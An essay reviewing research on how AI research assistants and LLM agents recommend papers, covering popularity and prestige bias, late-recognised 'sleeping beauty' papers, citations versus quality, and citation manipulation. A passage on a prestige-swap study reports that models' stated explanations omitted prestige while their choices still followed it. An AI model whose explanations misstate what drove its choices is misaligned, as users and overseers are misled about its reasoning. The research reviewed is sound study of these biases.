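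An AI assistant could therefore narrow what alignment researchers read even without ranking papers by popularity. If thousands of researchers asked the same model which new papers deserve their time, and it saw only the abstracts, each researcher might get a sensible list. But the lists would overlap heavily, and some papers would be on none of them. A hundred human colleagues would disagree more, so an unusual paper would have a better chance of finding at least one reader.

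The agents' agreement could reflect good judgement, since some of the 114 papers may well be more useful to a general reader. It could also reflect a bias that all the agents share, and the experiment can't separate the two because it has no independent measure of quality. The agents' choices correlated only modestly with citations (0.288 without counts) and almost not at all with downloads (0.044), so the agents were not just reproducing the papers' existing popularity. However, papers published in 2025 had not had long to collect citations.

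Several features of the design limit how far the results apply. All the agents used the same model at low reasoning effort, with no assigned backgrounds or specialisms. Researchers working on particular problems would give an assistant more detail than a general request to pick papers, and their different requests should lead to more varied lists. The agents also never had to read the papers they chose, so choosing one committed them to no further work. All the papers had passed the same journal's review in the same year. A mixture of conference papers and forum posts on alignment would vary much more in quality and style, and the agents might respond to it differently.

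### Thirteen other models

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab with 168,480 agents running on 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models, which provides evidence on whether these patterns are peculiar to one model. Each agent was given an age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw no recommendation counts, some saw counts beside a randomly ordered list, and others saw counts with the most recommended songs at the top. Each group contained only one model, so the study does not show what happens when a group mixes models.

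The table compares the average Gini coefficients with those from the original Music Lab. "Reasoning models" are those that work through a problem before answering.

| Readers | No counts | Rise with counts | Rise with counts and a sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.311 |
| Reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.129 | 0.194 |
| Other models | 0.395 | 0.342 | 0.443 |

Even with varied backgrounds and musical preferences, both kinds of model made much more concentrated choices than people did before they saw any counts. So shared taste isn't unique to GPT-5.6 Sol or to economics papers. The comparison with people is rough, because the models read lyrics while people listened to recordings of different songs.

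The other models followed the crowd more than people did. The reasoning models appear to have followed it less, but they also started closer to the maximum, so they had less room to rise. With a sorted list, both people and reasoning models rose about 40% of the way from their starting point to the maximum. Other measures give clearer evidence that more capable models are less easily influenced. Models that scored higher on a general capability index stayed closer to their independent choices and produced more predictable results. With a sorted list, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were all slightly more predictable than people.

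Early choices still strongly influenced the models. When the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later recommendations better than the independent group's preferences did, for every model. The models also did not reliably correct themselves as people had. With a sorted list, the match between recommendations and independent preferences changed little on average from the first half of a run to the second.

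People and models also seem to respond to sorting for different reasons. When the order was random, people strongly favoured songs near the top of the list, but most of the models chose about equally from every position. Hashemi and colleagues told the models when a list was in order of popularity, so the models may have been reacting to that information instead of the position. An assistant that receives a complete list of papers without counts might therefore be less affected by their order than a person. That would not help with papers the search step never retrieved, or with research agents that can see what other agents have chosen.

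If more capable models follow the crowd less, shared taste may account for more of the narrowing. Before seeing any counts, the reasoning models had more concentrated preferences than the others, although five models are too few to establish a trend. Reducing one cause of narrowing could leave the other unchanged or even make it worse.

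## How AI assistants choose which papers to recommend

Chupilkin gave the AI readers every abstract in the collection, but an AI research assistant usually receives only the papers that a search system has found. Popularity can influence the assistant's recommendations in three ways. The search formula may include citation counts. The model may receive a paper's citation count and venue along with its abstract, and these may affect what it recommends. Or the model may have learned in training to favour well-known work, even without this information. A company can document its search formula, but finding out what a model has learned takes experiments.

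### What the tools rank by

Consensus, an AI search engine for research papers, openly uses popularity to rank results. Tay (2025), a university librarian, explains in *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* that it takes the top 1,500 results for a query, reranks them by relevance, citation count, recency and journal reputation, and then refines the top 20. Tay believes that few of the newer tools rank by quality so explicitly, and warns that journal-based signals of quality can be biased.

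Keenious ranks papers by relevance first and then makes what it calls modest adjustments. Papers move up if they are recent, have many citations, have more citations than is usual for their field and year, or appeared in a venue on a Norwegian register of scientific publications. The adjustments only reorder papers of similar relevance, but they can still determine which ones a reader sees first.

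Elicit describes its ranking in two ways. On its search page, Elicit says it ranks papers mainly by similarity to the query, also considers "features like citation count and recency", and then has language models reorder the top 1,000 by relevance. In its guidance on citing the tool, Elicit mentions only topical relevance and a top 500. The two accounts may refer to different versions or features, but someone who read only the guidance wouldn't know that Elicit considers citation counts.

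Popularity affects other tools' recommendations less directly. ResearchRabbit starts from papers the user has chosen and looks for others that share citations, references or authors with them, or have a similar meaning. A much-cited paper has more chances to share one of these links. ResearchRabbit says it corrects for unfair promotion but gives no details. *Paper Finder*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), ranks papers by relevance and any other criteria in the query, so a user who asks for "influential" papers is asking for popular ones. Ai2 (2025) says the tool is meant to cover niche and hard-to-find papers.

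A tool can also favour certain papers because the database it searches favours them. Consensus and Elicit both draw on Semantic Scholar, Ai2's academic search engine. According to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2025), Semantic Scholar's developers wrote that it emphasises "direct title matches and highly-cited papers with recent publication dates". A company that takes only the data from Semantic Scholar and ranks the papers itself would avoid this.

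### Asta's changing references

Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa audited Asta, a research assistant that Ai2 launched in August 2025. When a user asks Asta to summarise the literature, it runs two searches on Semantic Scholar. A keyword search covers about 108 million abstracts, and a search by meaning covers passages from more than 12 million full papers. Asta collects up to 20 abstracts and 256 passages and scores them by meaning and matching words. A slower model then picks the best 50. Asta extracts quotations and writes a report around them.

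None of the scoring steps uses citation counts, though the keyword search may carry over Semantic Scholar's emphasis on highly cited papers. Asta can also cite a paper mentioned in a passage it quotes, which could favor highly cited papers because they are mentioned more often. Citing papers this way could help explain why, for half the questions in the first round of the audit, Asta's report cited more papers than the search had marked as relevant.

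In the audit, Asta answered ten questions about the study of science on 29 October 2025 and the same ten again on 2 November. Its reports cited 262 references in the first round and 273 in the second, but the references often differed. Only 13 of the 38 references in the first report on whether open-access papers attract more citations appeared in the second, compared with 21 of 22 for the question on schools of thought in research evaluation.

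This instability makes an AI-written review hard to reproduce. Depending on which references change, it could also widen what a community reads, since two researchers who ask the same question may get different papers. If only the obscure references change, all researchers still get the same famous papers, and each obscure paper reaches only some of them. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa didn't compare the citation counts of the references that stayed with the counts of those that changed.

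Asta found both famous and obscure work. In the first round, 56 of the 262 references had more than 100 citations and 28 had none. Without human-written reviews of the same ten questions to compare against, it is hard to say whether Asta favoured popular papers or just found the ones that existed.

### Counting what Asta cites

Ai2 has a much larger record of which papers Asta cites. In *Making AI citations count with Asta*, Atmakuri, Singh and Downey (2025) released counts of how often Asta had cited each paper across 113,292 questions, and planned to update them weekly. The data covered almost five million citations to about two million papers. The five most-cited papers were all well-known studies of language models, and the fifth was about training them with human feedback. Most of Asta's users at the time were AI researchers, so this list reflects their questions as well as how Asta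 selects papers.

Atmakuri and colleagues also compared Asta's citations with those in papers published over the same months. They took an equal number of citations from each source and kept only papers that both had cited.

| Most-cited papers in each source | Share of Asta's citations | Share of human authors' citations |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| Top 10% | 36.8% | 49.7% |
| Top 50% | 76.2% | 81.5% |

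In corrected figures from November 2026, Asta spread its citations more evenly than human authors did. In the original comparison, 9.2% of Asta's citations went to the top 1%, against 30.6% for human authors. That comparison made Asta look more even than it was because it didn't allow for the tool's smaller number of citations.

Atmakuri and colleagues find no evidence that Asta concentrates attention on already popular papers more than people do. However, they ranked each source's papers by how often that source cited them, not by how famous the papers already were. Asta would do well on this measure if it spread its citations evenly over a few thousand classics. The comparison also leaves out every paper that either source ignored. The result is still good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that an assistant recommends the same handful of papers whatever the question.

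The release was meant to give researchers credit when an AI system relies on their work. It also creates a new measure of popularity, which could reinforce itself if search tools used it to rank papers or showed it to AI readers like Chupilkin's. Atmakuri and colleagues raise a related problem, Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Researchers might write papers to attract AI citations rather than to contribute something useful.

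### References from a model's memory

The clearest evidence that models have learned to prefer famous papers comes from tests in which the model cannot search. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) hid the references in papers from four leading AI conferences and asked GPT-4 to fill them in. The papers came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their reference lists. Its suggestions were similar to the human authors' choices but favoured highly cited work more strongly. The difference remained after the team adjusted for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue.

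In a larger study across many disciplines, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest as many references as each paper really had, 274,951 in total. About 90% of the suggestions that matched a real paper were among the top 10% most cited in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the rate among the papers' actual references.

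Only about 43% of GPT-4o's suggestions matched a real paper, which could exaggerate the measured preference for highly cited work. A model is more likely to reproduce a famous paper's details correctly. If it gets an obscure paper's details wrong, the reference fails to match and is left out of the analysis. Algaba and colleagues tested for this by comparing GPT-4o's real references with an equal number of the most-cited references from each paper's own list. GPT-4o's were still more highly cited.

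These results may not carry over to assistants that search. Without search, a model can only recall papers from its training data, which probably mentioned famous papers most. A search tool can show it obscure papers that were not in that data. Algaba and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may not reflect normal use, and expect search-based tools to have effects more like those of earlier academic search engines. Memory could still influence a searching assistant when the model writes queries or fills gaps in the results. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa found that Asta labelled some claims "LLM memory" when it had no passage to support them.

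Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, found a similar preference in six models. They took more than 63,000 passages containing citations from 1,746 papers at leading language-processing conferences and had the models write replacement sentences with their own citations. The models cited popular and older papers more than the human authors had. The gap was wider where the human authors had cited a paper to draw a contrast, which they often did with recent, specialised work. The models also cited less critically. If the same happens in alignment research, AI-written reviews may leave out some of the papers that challenge a dominant approach. However, the human authors often cited people close to them in the network of co-authors, while the models cited more widely across it.

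### Identical abstracts with different prestige

Famous papers may also be better, so a model that prefers them isn't necessarily responding to fame. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) separated fame from quality in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* by keeping each paper's title and abstract the same and changing only its authority metadata. They adapted this method from studies of hiring discrimination, in which employers receive equivalent CVs under different names.

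The team wrote 250 questions on 25 areas of computer science. For each one, a model saw ten papers and recommended one. It could read each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and citation count, along with its authors' affiliations and h-indices. (An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) The models answered every question with three versions of the list:

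- **Original:** every paper had its true metadata.
- **Swapped:** high-prestige and low-prestige papers exchanged metadata. In one case, a paper with 767 citations from a leading conference traded places with one that had 60 citations and a much less prestigious venue.
- **Inflated:** papers of middling prestige received elite venues and affiliations, h-indices of 50 to 80, and three to five times their real citations.

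Eight models produced 17,898 usable answers under three instructions, one neutral and two that told the model to ignore signs of prestige. Across all three, swapping the metadata changed 39.2% of recommendations, and inflating it changed 21.7%. Under the neutral instruction alone, swapping changed 44.2%.

Swapping affected the three frontier models least, changing 22.4% of recommendations from GPT-5.4, 24.8% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26.9% from Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 33.2% to 63.2% for five small open models. The frontier models answered without extended reasoning, which might have reduced the effect. On questions about language-model alignment, swapping changed 27.3% of recommendations across all eight models, the second-lowest rate of the 25 topics. This is mildly reassuring, but the rate is based on only ten questions.

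In a pilot, Jinadu and colleagues showed three small open models ten entries with the same title and abstract but different metadata, and measured how well each signal predicted the models' choices. The resulting weights add up to 1, so they show each signal's relative importance, not the size of the overall effect.

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Venue | 0.353 |
| Authors' median h-index | 0.292 |
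| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.187 |
| Citation count | 0.137 |
| Affiliation | 0.031 |

In the pilot, venue counted for more than twice as much as citations. If current assistants behave the same way, a tool that ignored citation counts could still favour established work. Alignment research might suffer more than most fields, because so much of it appears on forums and company blogs rather than in academic venues. The pilot included neither forum posts nor frontier models, so this is only a guess.

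### How much of the change was random?

A language model given the same list twice may recommend a different paper the second time, just as Asta changed its references. Jinadu and colleagues ran each combination once, with default settings that allow random variation. Some of the 39.2% would therefore have changed even with unchanged metadata, and the experiment doesn't measure how much.

Random variation should affect the inflated lists about as much as the swapped ones, so as a rough limit, it probably accounts for no more than the 21.7% that changed when the team inflated the metadata. Subtracting that leaves at least 17.5 percentage points of the swapping result that random variation probably doesn't explain. For the frontier models, the same subtraction leaves 10 to 13 points.

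The swap also shifted the overall distribution of recommendations. The share going to papers whose real prestige was high fell from 52.1% to 32.5%, while the share going to low-prestige papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Random variation alone would not cause this shift, because it changes individual answers but the gains and losses should roughly cancel out. Prestige must therefore have affected a substantial share of the choices, perhaps half the headline figure or more.

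It is less clear that the models favored prestigious papers. When author and venue details were swapped, only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to a paper with a higher prestige score, whereas a model that chose by prestige alone would have switched to a higher-scoring paper nearly every time. A paper that lost its famous authors and venue may have become less attractive, leaving the model to choose among nine others, most of which also lacked famous authors and venues.

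Inflating papers' credentials shifted recommendations in a clearer direction, with 68.2% of changes going to the more prestigious side. Even so, the inflated papers gained little overall. They received 27.1% of recommendations, compared with 25.6% expected by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. This suggests that these models relied on prestige fairly inconsistently.

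Evidence from outside science is more favourable to language models. Jinadu and colleagues cite Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), who found that language models showed less popularity bias than traditional recommendation systems when recommending films. A film recommender has no equivalent of an h-index or a prestigious conference to use, so the result may not apply to research papers.

### Telling a model to ignore prestige

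The mild instruction was to judge papers only on technical contribution, methods and relevance, and to disregard author fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. The strong instruction was more emphatic, also ruled out publication venues, and limited the models to the abstract. The table shows how often swapping the metadata changed the recommendation. The strong-instruction figures for individual models are derived from their combined rates.

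| | Neutral | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.2% | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.6% | 32.0% | 21.2% |
| All eight models | 44.2% | 41.9% | 31.4% |

The mild instruction seems to have made the three frontier models more sensitive to prestige, though the increase was statistically significant only for the three together (3.9 points, p = 0.02). This may be because the instruction did not mention venue, the strongest signal in the pilot, and a model told to ignore every other sign of prestige might rely on venue more. Jinadu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

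The strong instruction helped all eight models, though it made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. It also barely reduced the effect of inflated metadata, which changed 21.8% of recommendations under the neutral instruction and 21.0% under the strong one.

Instructions changed the models' explanations much more than their recommendations. The share of answers that mentioned prestige fell from 31.6% under the neutral instruction to 7.6% under the strong one. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that anyone who checks for bias by reading a model's explanations will underestimate it. The gap between explanations and recommendations is probably smaller than it looks, because some of the changed recommendations were random and no instruction about prestige would prevent those. But a user can't assume that an assistant ignored a paper's venue just because its explanation didn't mention it.

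### Hiding prestige altogether

A more reliable solution is to hide prestige information from the model. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues did this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), using 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts, invented the authors, shuffled the years, and hid venues and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews or position pieces. For each piece, the model was given 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten.

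The models still cited the same papers most often. The top 10% of papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the model had chosen at random. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, which would almost never happen with random choices. Each piece would cite about 10 of the 120 papers, so a given paper would have a 110/120 chance of being left out of any one piece and a (110/120)^120 chance, or about 3 in 100,000, of being left out of all 120.

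Chupilkin's agents also had similar preferences when they saw no counts, but they all ran on one model. Here, models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company. Even the best mixture of the eleven models retained 55% of the excess concentration, so a researcher who consults several assistants will get less variety than they might expect.

Eight human experts did the same task for 53 of the sets, and their combined choices showed no shared favourites. One expert completed 41 of the 53, which weakens the comparison. The experts' choices were also statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so they provide no evidence that people chose better papers. They do suggest that competent readers would not necessarily reach the models' ranking from the same abstracts.

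Alemohammad and colleagues leave open why the models favour the same papers. The models may have learned a consensus about which papers matter, or they may favour text that sounds like a citable paper. Hiding the metadata did not remove the preference, but in pilot runs with no limit on references, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favourites. Their shared preference therefore matters most when someone asks for a short list.

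## Papers recognised late, and how well citations track quality

Ranking little-cited papers low does harm only if some of them deserve readers. One way to check is to look for papers that almost nobody cited for years but researchers later found valuable. Another is to compare citation counts with a separate measure of quality, such as experts' scores or whether a finding holds up when someone repeats the experiment.

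### How often recognition comes late

A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that goes unnoticed for a long time and then suddenly attracts many citations. The term comes from *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004), which calls the person whose citation ends the sleep the "prince". When van Raan evaluated research, scientists often told him that their uncited papers were ahead of their time. He called this the Mendel syndrome, after Gregor Mendel, whose work on plant heredity went unrecognised for 34 years. He wanted to know how often such papers are eventually recognised.

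Van Raan measured how long each paper slept, how deeply, and how often it was cited in the four years afterwards. A sleep was deep if the paper averaged at most one citation a year, excluding self-citations, and lighter if it averaged between one and two. The table gives his results for ten-year sleeps among the roughly one million papers from 1988.

| Citations in the four years after the sleep | Papers after a deep sleep | Papers after a lighter sleep |
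|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 41 | 276 |
| 31–40 | 6 | 29 |
| 41–50 | 0 | 5 |
| 51–60 | 1 | 0 |
| More than 60 | 0 | 1 |

Only 48 papers in a million were hardly cited for ten years and then received more than 20 citations in the next four. In the formula van Raan fitted to his data, doubling the number of later citations makes such papers about 97 times rarer, and doubling the length of the period when they are hardly cited makes them six or seven times rarer. With looser definitions, he estimated that each year's papers would include between 100 and 1,000 "sleeping beauties", as these late-recognised papers are called.

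### A score without cut-offs

Any such count depends on where one draws the line. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided cut-offs by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient B:

B = sum of (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), for every year t from 0 to t_m

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t after publication, and t_m is the year with the most citations. ℓ_t is the height, in year t, of a straight line from the first year's count to the peak. A paper scores highly if its citations stay far below this line for a long time. Dividing by c_t penalises early citations.

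If a paper has no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10, its line rises by 2 a year. The gaps are then 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, which add up to 90. The table compares this paper with two other invented papers that reach the same peak.

| Citations in years 0 to 9 | Citations in year 10 | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 90 |
| 2 every year | 20 | 40.5 |
| 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18 | 20 | 0 |

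Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers from more than a century of science, after excluding almost 13 million that had never been cited. They found no gap in the scores separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers, and concluded that late recognition is far from exceptional. The top 1% of papers started at a score of about 33 and the top 0.1% at about 90.5, so the first paper in the table would just miss the top 0.1%. If it had only eight citations in year 10, it would score 36, still enough for the top 1%. Van Raan's much lower figures are compatible with this, because he counted only papers that woke strongly after a long sleep.

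Growth in the literature could produce late peaks by itself, because more papers in later years means more citations. The team tested this by randomly reshuffling the citations among physics papers, keeping each paper's total and never letting a paper cite a later one. The highest score in the reshuffled data was 30, compared with 1,722 in the real data. A simulation of cumulative advantage also failed to produce the high scores. Real papers can recover from a bad start more dramatically than that model allows, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about entrenchment.

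### What ended the sleep

Physics, chemistry and mathematics produced the most papers in the top 0.1%, and multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science* ranked third among the subject categories. Publication in a prestigious journal evidently doesn't protect a paper from neglect, and neither does a famous author. The 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete has one of the highest scores, and its citations rose sharply only decades later.

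Sometimes papers on the same topic gain recognition together. Five of the nine highest-scoring papers in the physics data are about double exchange, a magnetic mechanism that theorists described in the 1950s and that became popular in the 1990s. More often, researchers in another discipline find a use for the work. About 80% of the 1,000 top-scoring papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a split in a karate club went almost unnoticed for some 30 years, until network scientists adopted the club's friendships as a standard test for their algorithms. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, van Raan later found that 16% of sleeping beauties in physics gained recognition when a patent mentioned them.

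*The man who studied delayed recognition, and then suffered it* (2026) recounts that an article on delayed recognition by Eugene Garfield, who founded the citation index behind Web of Science, was itself little cited for 28 years. Van Raan's 2004 paper brought it to researchers' attention. By September 2025, Garfield's article had 45 citations in Scopus, 93 in Web of Science and 205 in Google Scholar, so how neglected a paper looks also depends on the database.

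### One paper under two rankings

The most extreme case in van Raan's 2004 study was a 1986 paper by the physicist Larry Romans on supergravity in ten dimensions. By van Raan's count, nobody other than Romans cited it for ten years, and then it received 64 citations in four years. The table compares it with a hypothetical paper that gets six citations every year, on the assumption that Romans's 64 citations were spread evenly over those four years.

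| Years since publication | Romans, total | Rival, total | Romans, last two years | Rival, last two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| 12 | 32 | 72 | 32 | 12 |
| 14 | 64 | 84 | 32 | 12 |

While Romans's paper was rarely cited, a citation ranking and a momentum ranking would both have put it at the bottom. Once its citations picked up, a ranking by the last two years' citations would have moved it past the rival paper within nine months. A ranking by total citations would have taken six years to do so, if both papers' citation rates had held steady.

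Momentum would have helped only after someone had found the paper. That happened because Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the same phenomenon in 1995 and a colleague remembered that Romans had written about it. Van Raan thinks it probably helped that Romans's paper had come from the institute where the two worked. A search by meaning might have made the same connection without a colleague happening to remember the paper, but perhaps not much earlier, because string theorists had little use for the result until the 1990s.

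### Novel papers start slowly

Sleeping beauties are extreme cases, but unusual work in general faces a milder delay in recognition. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied 1,056,936 papers from 2001, and summarised the results on VoxEU, an economics research website. They scored each paper's novelty by the pairs of journals it cited that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant areas. Only 11% of papers contained any new pair. They called papers with scores in the top 1% of their field highly novel.

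Over 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being in the most-cited 1% of their field and year than comparable papers with no new pairs. But with less than three years of citations counted, they were less likely to be among the most cited, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain a clear advantage. The extra citations came from other fields, and highly novel papers appeared in journals whose impact factor (the average number of recent citations per article) was 18% lower.

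A ranking by recent citations, venue or standing within the field would therefore disadvantage these papers in their first years. This matters for alignment because much of its literature is new. Most of the AI safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted at conferences date from 2025, so they are still at the age when highly novel work lags.

The advantage is modest, though. If 1% of ordinary papers become big hits, 40% higher odds means about 1.4% of highly novel ones do. The study also measures success by citations, so it shows that early counts predict later counts poorly, but it doesn't test whether later counts reflect merit.

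### Citations and expert judgement

The best case for citations as a filter comes from the United Kingdom, where panels of experts score the work that universities submit for national assessments. According to *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022), an official comparison of papers from 2008 found a correlation of 0.2 between a paper's score and its citation count, and 0.3 when the count was adjusted for field and year. Both correlations are weak. If both measures followed a bell curve, the more cited of two papers would also have the higher score about 56% of the time at a correlation of 0.2 and 60% at 0.3, compared with 50% by chance.

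The true relationship may be stronger. Universities submit what they think is their best work, which removes many of the weak papers that citations might have identified. Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any measure can match their judgements. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, describe an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two separate panels reviewed the same submissions. The organisers estimated that about 60% of the decisions were arbitrary, compared with the 78% expected from pure chance.

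Citations track quality better for groups of papers than for single ones. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) reports that in a 2001 assessment of British music departments, departments' scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with their citations, but the figure for individual citation counts was 0.46. Luck and fashion partly cancel out across a department's output. A search tool ranks individual papers, so it relies on the weaker relationship.

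How well citations track quality also depends on the field. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022) notes that the correlation was zero or negative in five of the 36 British subject groups, including philosophy. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical branch of alignment, might resemble philosophy more than experimental machine learning in this respect. If so, a single citation formula for all alignment research would be least reliable for agent foundations, which already has the fewest papers.

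### Findings that fail when repeated

Repeating an experiment tests its quality without relying on reviewers' taste. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) examined 80 papers from psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science* that three large projects had tried to replicate. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. Only 12% of the later papers that cited a failed finding acknowledged the failure.

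Experts who bet on the outcomes beforehand predicted many of the failures. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. If a journal accepts papers that are either very solid or very striking, the striking papers it publishes will be less solid on average, even if the two qualities are unrelated among submissions. Alignment preprints and forum posts pass through no such filter, so the finding may not apply to them.

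Later, larger studies weaken the claim that less reliable papers are cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the citation gap is small and not statistically significant in the psychology project alone. Dougherty and Horne examined 190 replication attempts, of which 80 succeeded, and found strong evidence that citation counts did not predict success in either direction. They also checked 45,144 psychology and neuroscience articles for statistical errors. Articles with an error that changed whether a result was significant averaged 52 citations, compared with 47 for articles without one, but citations did not predict the error rate after adjusting for subfield, year and the number of tests.

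It is difficult to decide what counts as a failed replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied 13 definitions of success to replications of 164 papers, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the definition. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same project and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a verdict. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's "failed" group therefore probably includes some sound findings. However, random mistakes in classifying papers would usually shrink a gap in citations, so they are unlikely to explain the gap.

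Researchers also seem to respond to failed replications, but slowly. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy saw no significant change in citations afterwards, but their data ended in 2019, at most about four years after the replications. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers and estimated an average citation decline of only 14% over 14 years, with the effect growing over time. Hardwicke et al. (2021) found that even a replication that strongly contradicts the original study may not change how later papers cite the original.

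These studies suggest that citations measure interest better than correctness. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* uses citations as a proxy for what scientists find interesting, and agrees that they do not predict replication. A citation ranking can help a newcomer learn what a field is discussing, but it is much less useful for deciding which results to build on.

### For every neglected classic

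Stories about sleeping beauties, or papers recognised late, are selected with hindsight. People remember Mendel because his work turned out to be right, but they rarely discuss the papers that readers of his day rightly ignored. Judging how much a ranking loses by hiding little-cited papers requires knowing what share of them later prove valuable.

Few papers that are overlooked at first are recognised later. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them, or about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) used different thresholds and found that about one in a thousand medical papers with few or no early citations was recognised later. Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed papers will stay that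 way "simply because they are not interesting".

Such low rates would defeat even a very good detector. Imagine a tool that recognised 90% of the future sleeping beauties among those physics papers and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest. It would find 47 of the 52, along with almost 9,900 others, so a reader would have to go through about 210 flagged papers for each success. That may be too much for a person and quite affordable for an AI system, provided it can tell the difference when it reads them. (Some ranking methods instead adjust for a paper's age or reserve places for little-known work.)

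The rates count only papers that were eventually rediscovered. Citation data can't distinguish a valuable paper that nobody rediscovered from a worthless one. If late citations are a fair sign of value, one in 19,000 is therefore closer to a minimum for the share of uncited physics papers that deserved more attention. Nobody knows how much higher the true share is.

### Machine learning and alignment

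The tables of Ke and colleagues include several papers foundational to machine learning. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper behind principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data with many variables, has a B of 3,978 and an awakening year of 2002. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 paper on the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, has a B of 453 and an awakening year of 2001. Work can be well known even when its original paper is rarely cited. The perceptron was famous in its day, and people who learn a method from a textbook often don't cite its inventor.

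Alignment research is too young to offer many cases of late recognition. The shortest sleep in Van Raan's study was five years, followed by four years of citations, so a paper would have to date from about 2018 or earlier to qualify by the end of 2026. None of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro counted is old enough.

The closest example comes from the memory of the alignment researcher Leo Gao, who recalls that the 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues went almost unnoticed when it came out. The paper showed that language models improve predictably with more computation, data and parameters. Gao gave no citation counts, and yearly totals could hardly confirm or refute his account, since most papers have few citations in their first months. Any neglect was much shorter than that of any paper in van Raan's study. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which shared several authors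 with the scaling-laws paper, built on it four months later and won a best-paper award at NeurIPS that December. By March 2022, a team at DeepMind had published a well-known revision of the scaling laws.

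## Manipulated citation counts

Citation counts are informative because researchers normally cite only papers they know and have a use for. The counts become less informative when people try to raise them, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

Google Scholar ranks heavily by citations, and since 2011 it has offered public profiles showing each researcher's total citations and h-index. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked faculty, mostly at ten leading universities, how they judge candidates for jobs and promotion. Most considered citation counts, and over 60% of those who did took the numbers from Google Scholar. Only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, so the true shares are uncertain. A higher count can therefore bring a researcher readers and a job, whether or not anyone found the work useful.

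### Six false documents

Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013), in *The Google Scholar Experiment*, tested how easily false documents could raise Google Scholar citation counts. They invented a researcher and credited him with six documents. To make the documents, they copied text from their group's website and ran it through Google Translate. Each document cited the same 129 papers by the group. They put the files on a university web page in April 2012, and Google Scholar indexed them within a month.

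| Author | Citations before | Citations after | h-index before | h-index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado López-Cózar | 862 | 1,297 | 15 | 17 |
| Torres-Salinas | 227 | 416 | 9 | 11 |
| Robinson-García | 4 | 29 | 1 | 4 |

The least-cited author had the largest proportional gain. The false citations also raised the counts of co-authors and journals. The team calculated that one journal would have climbed from 20th to 5th among Spanish-language titles if Google had updated its journal ranking at the time.

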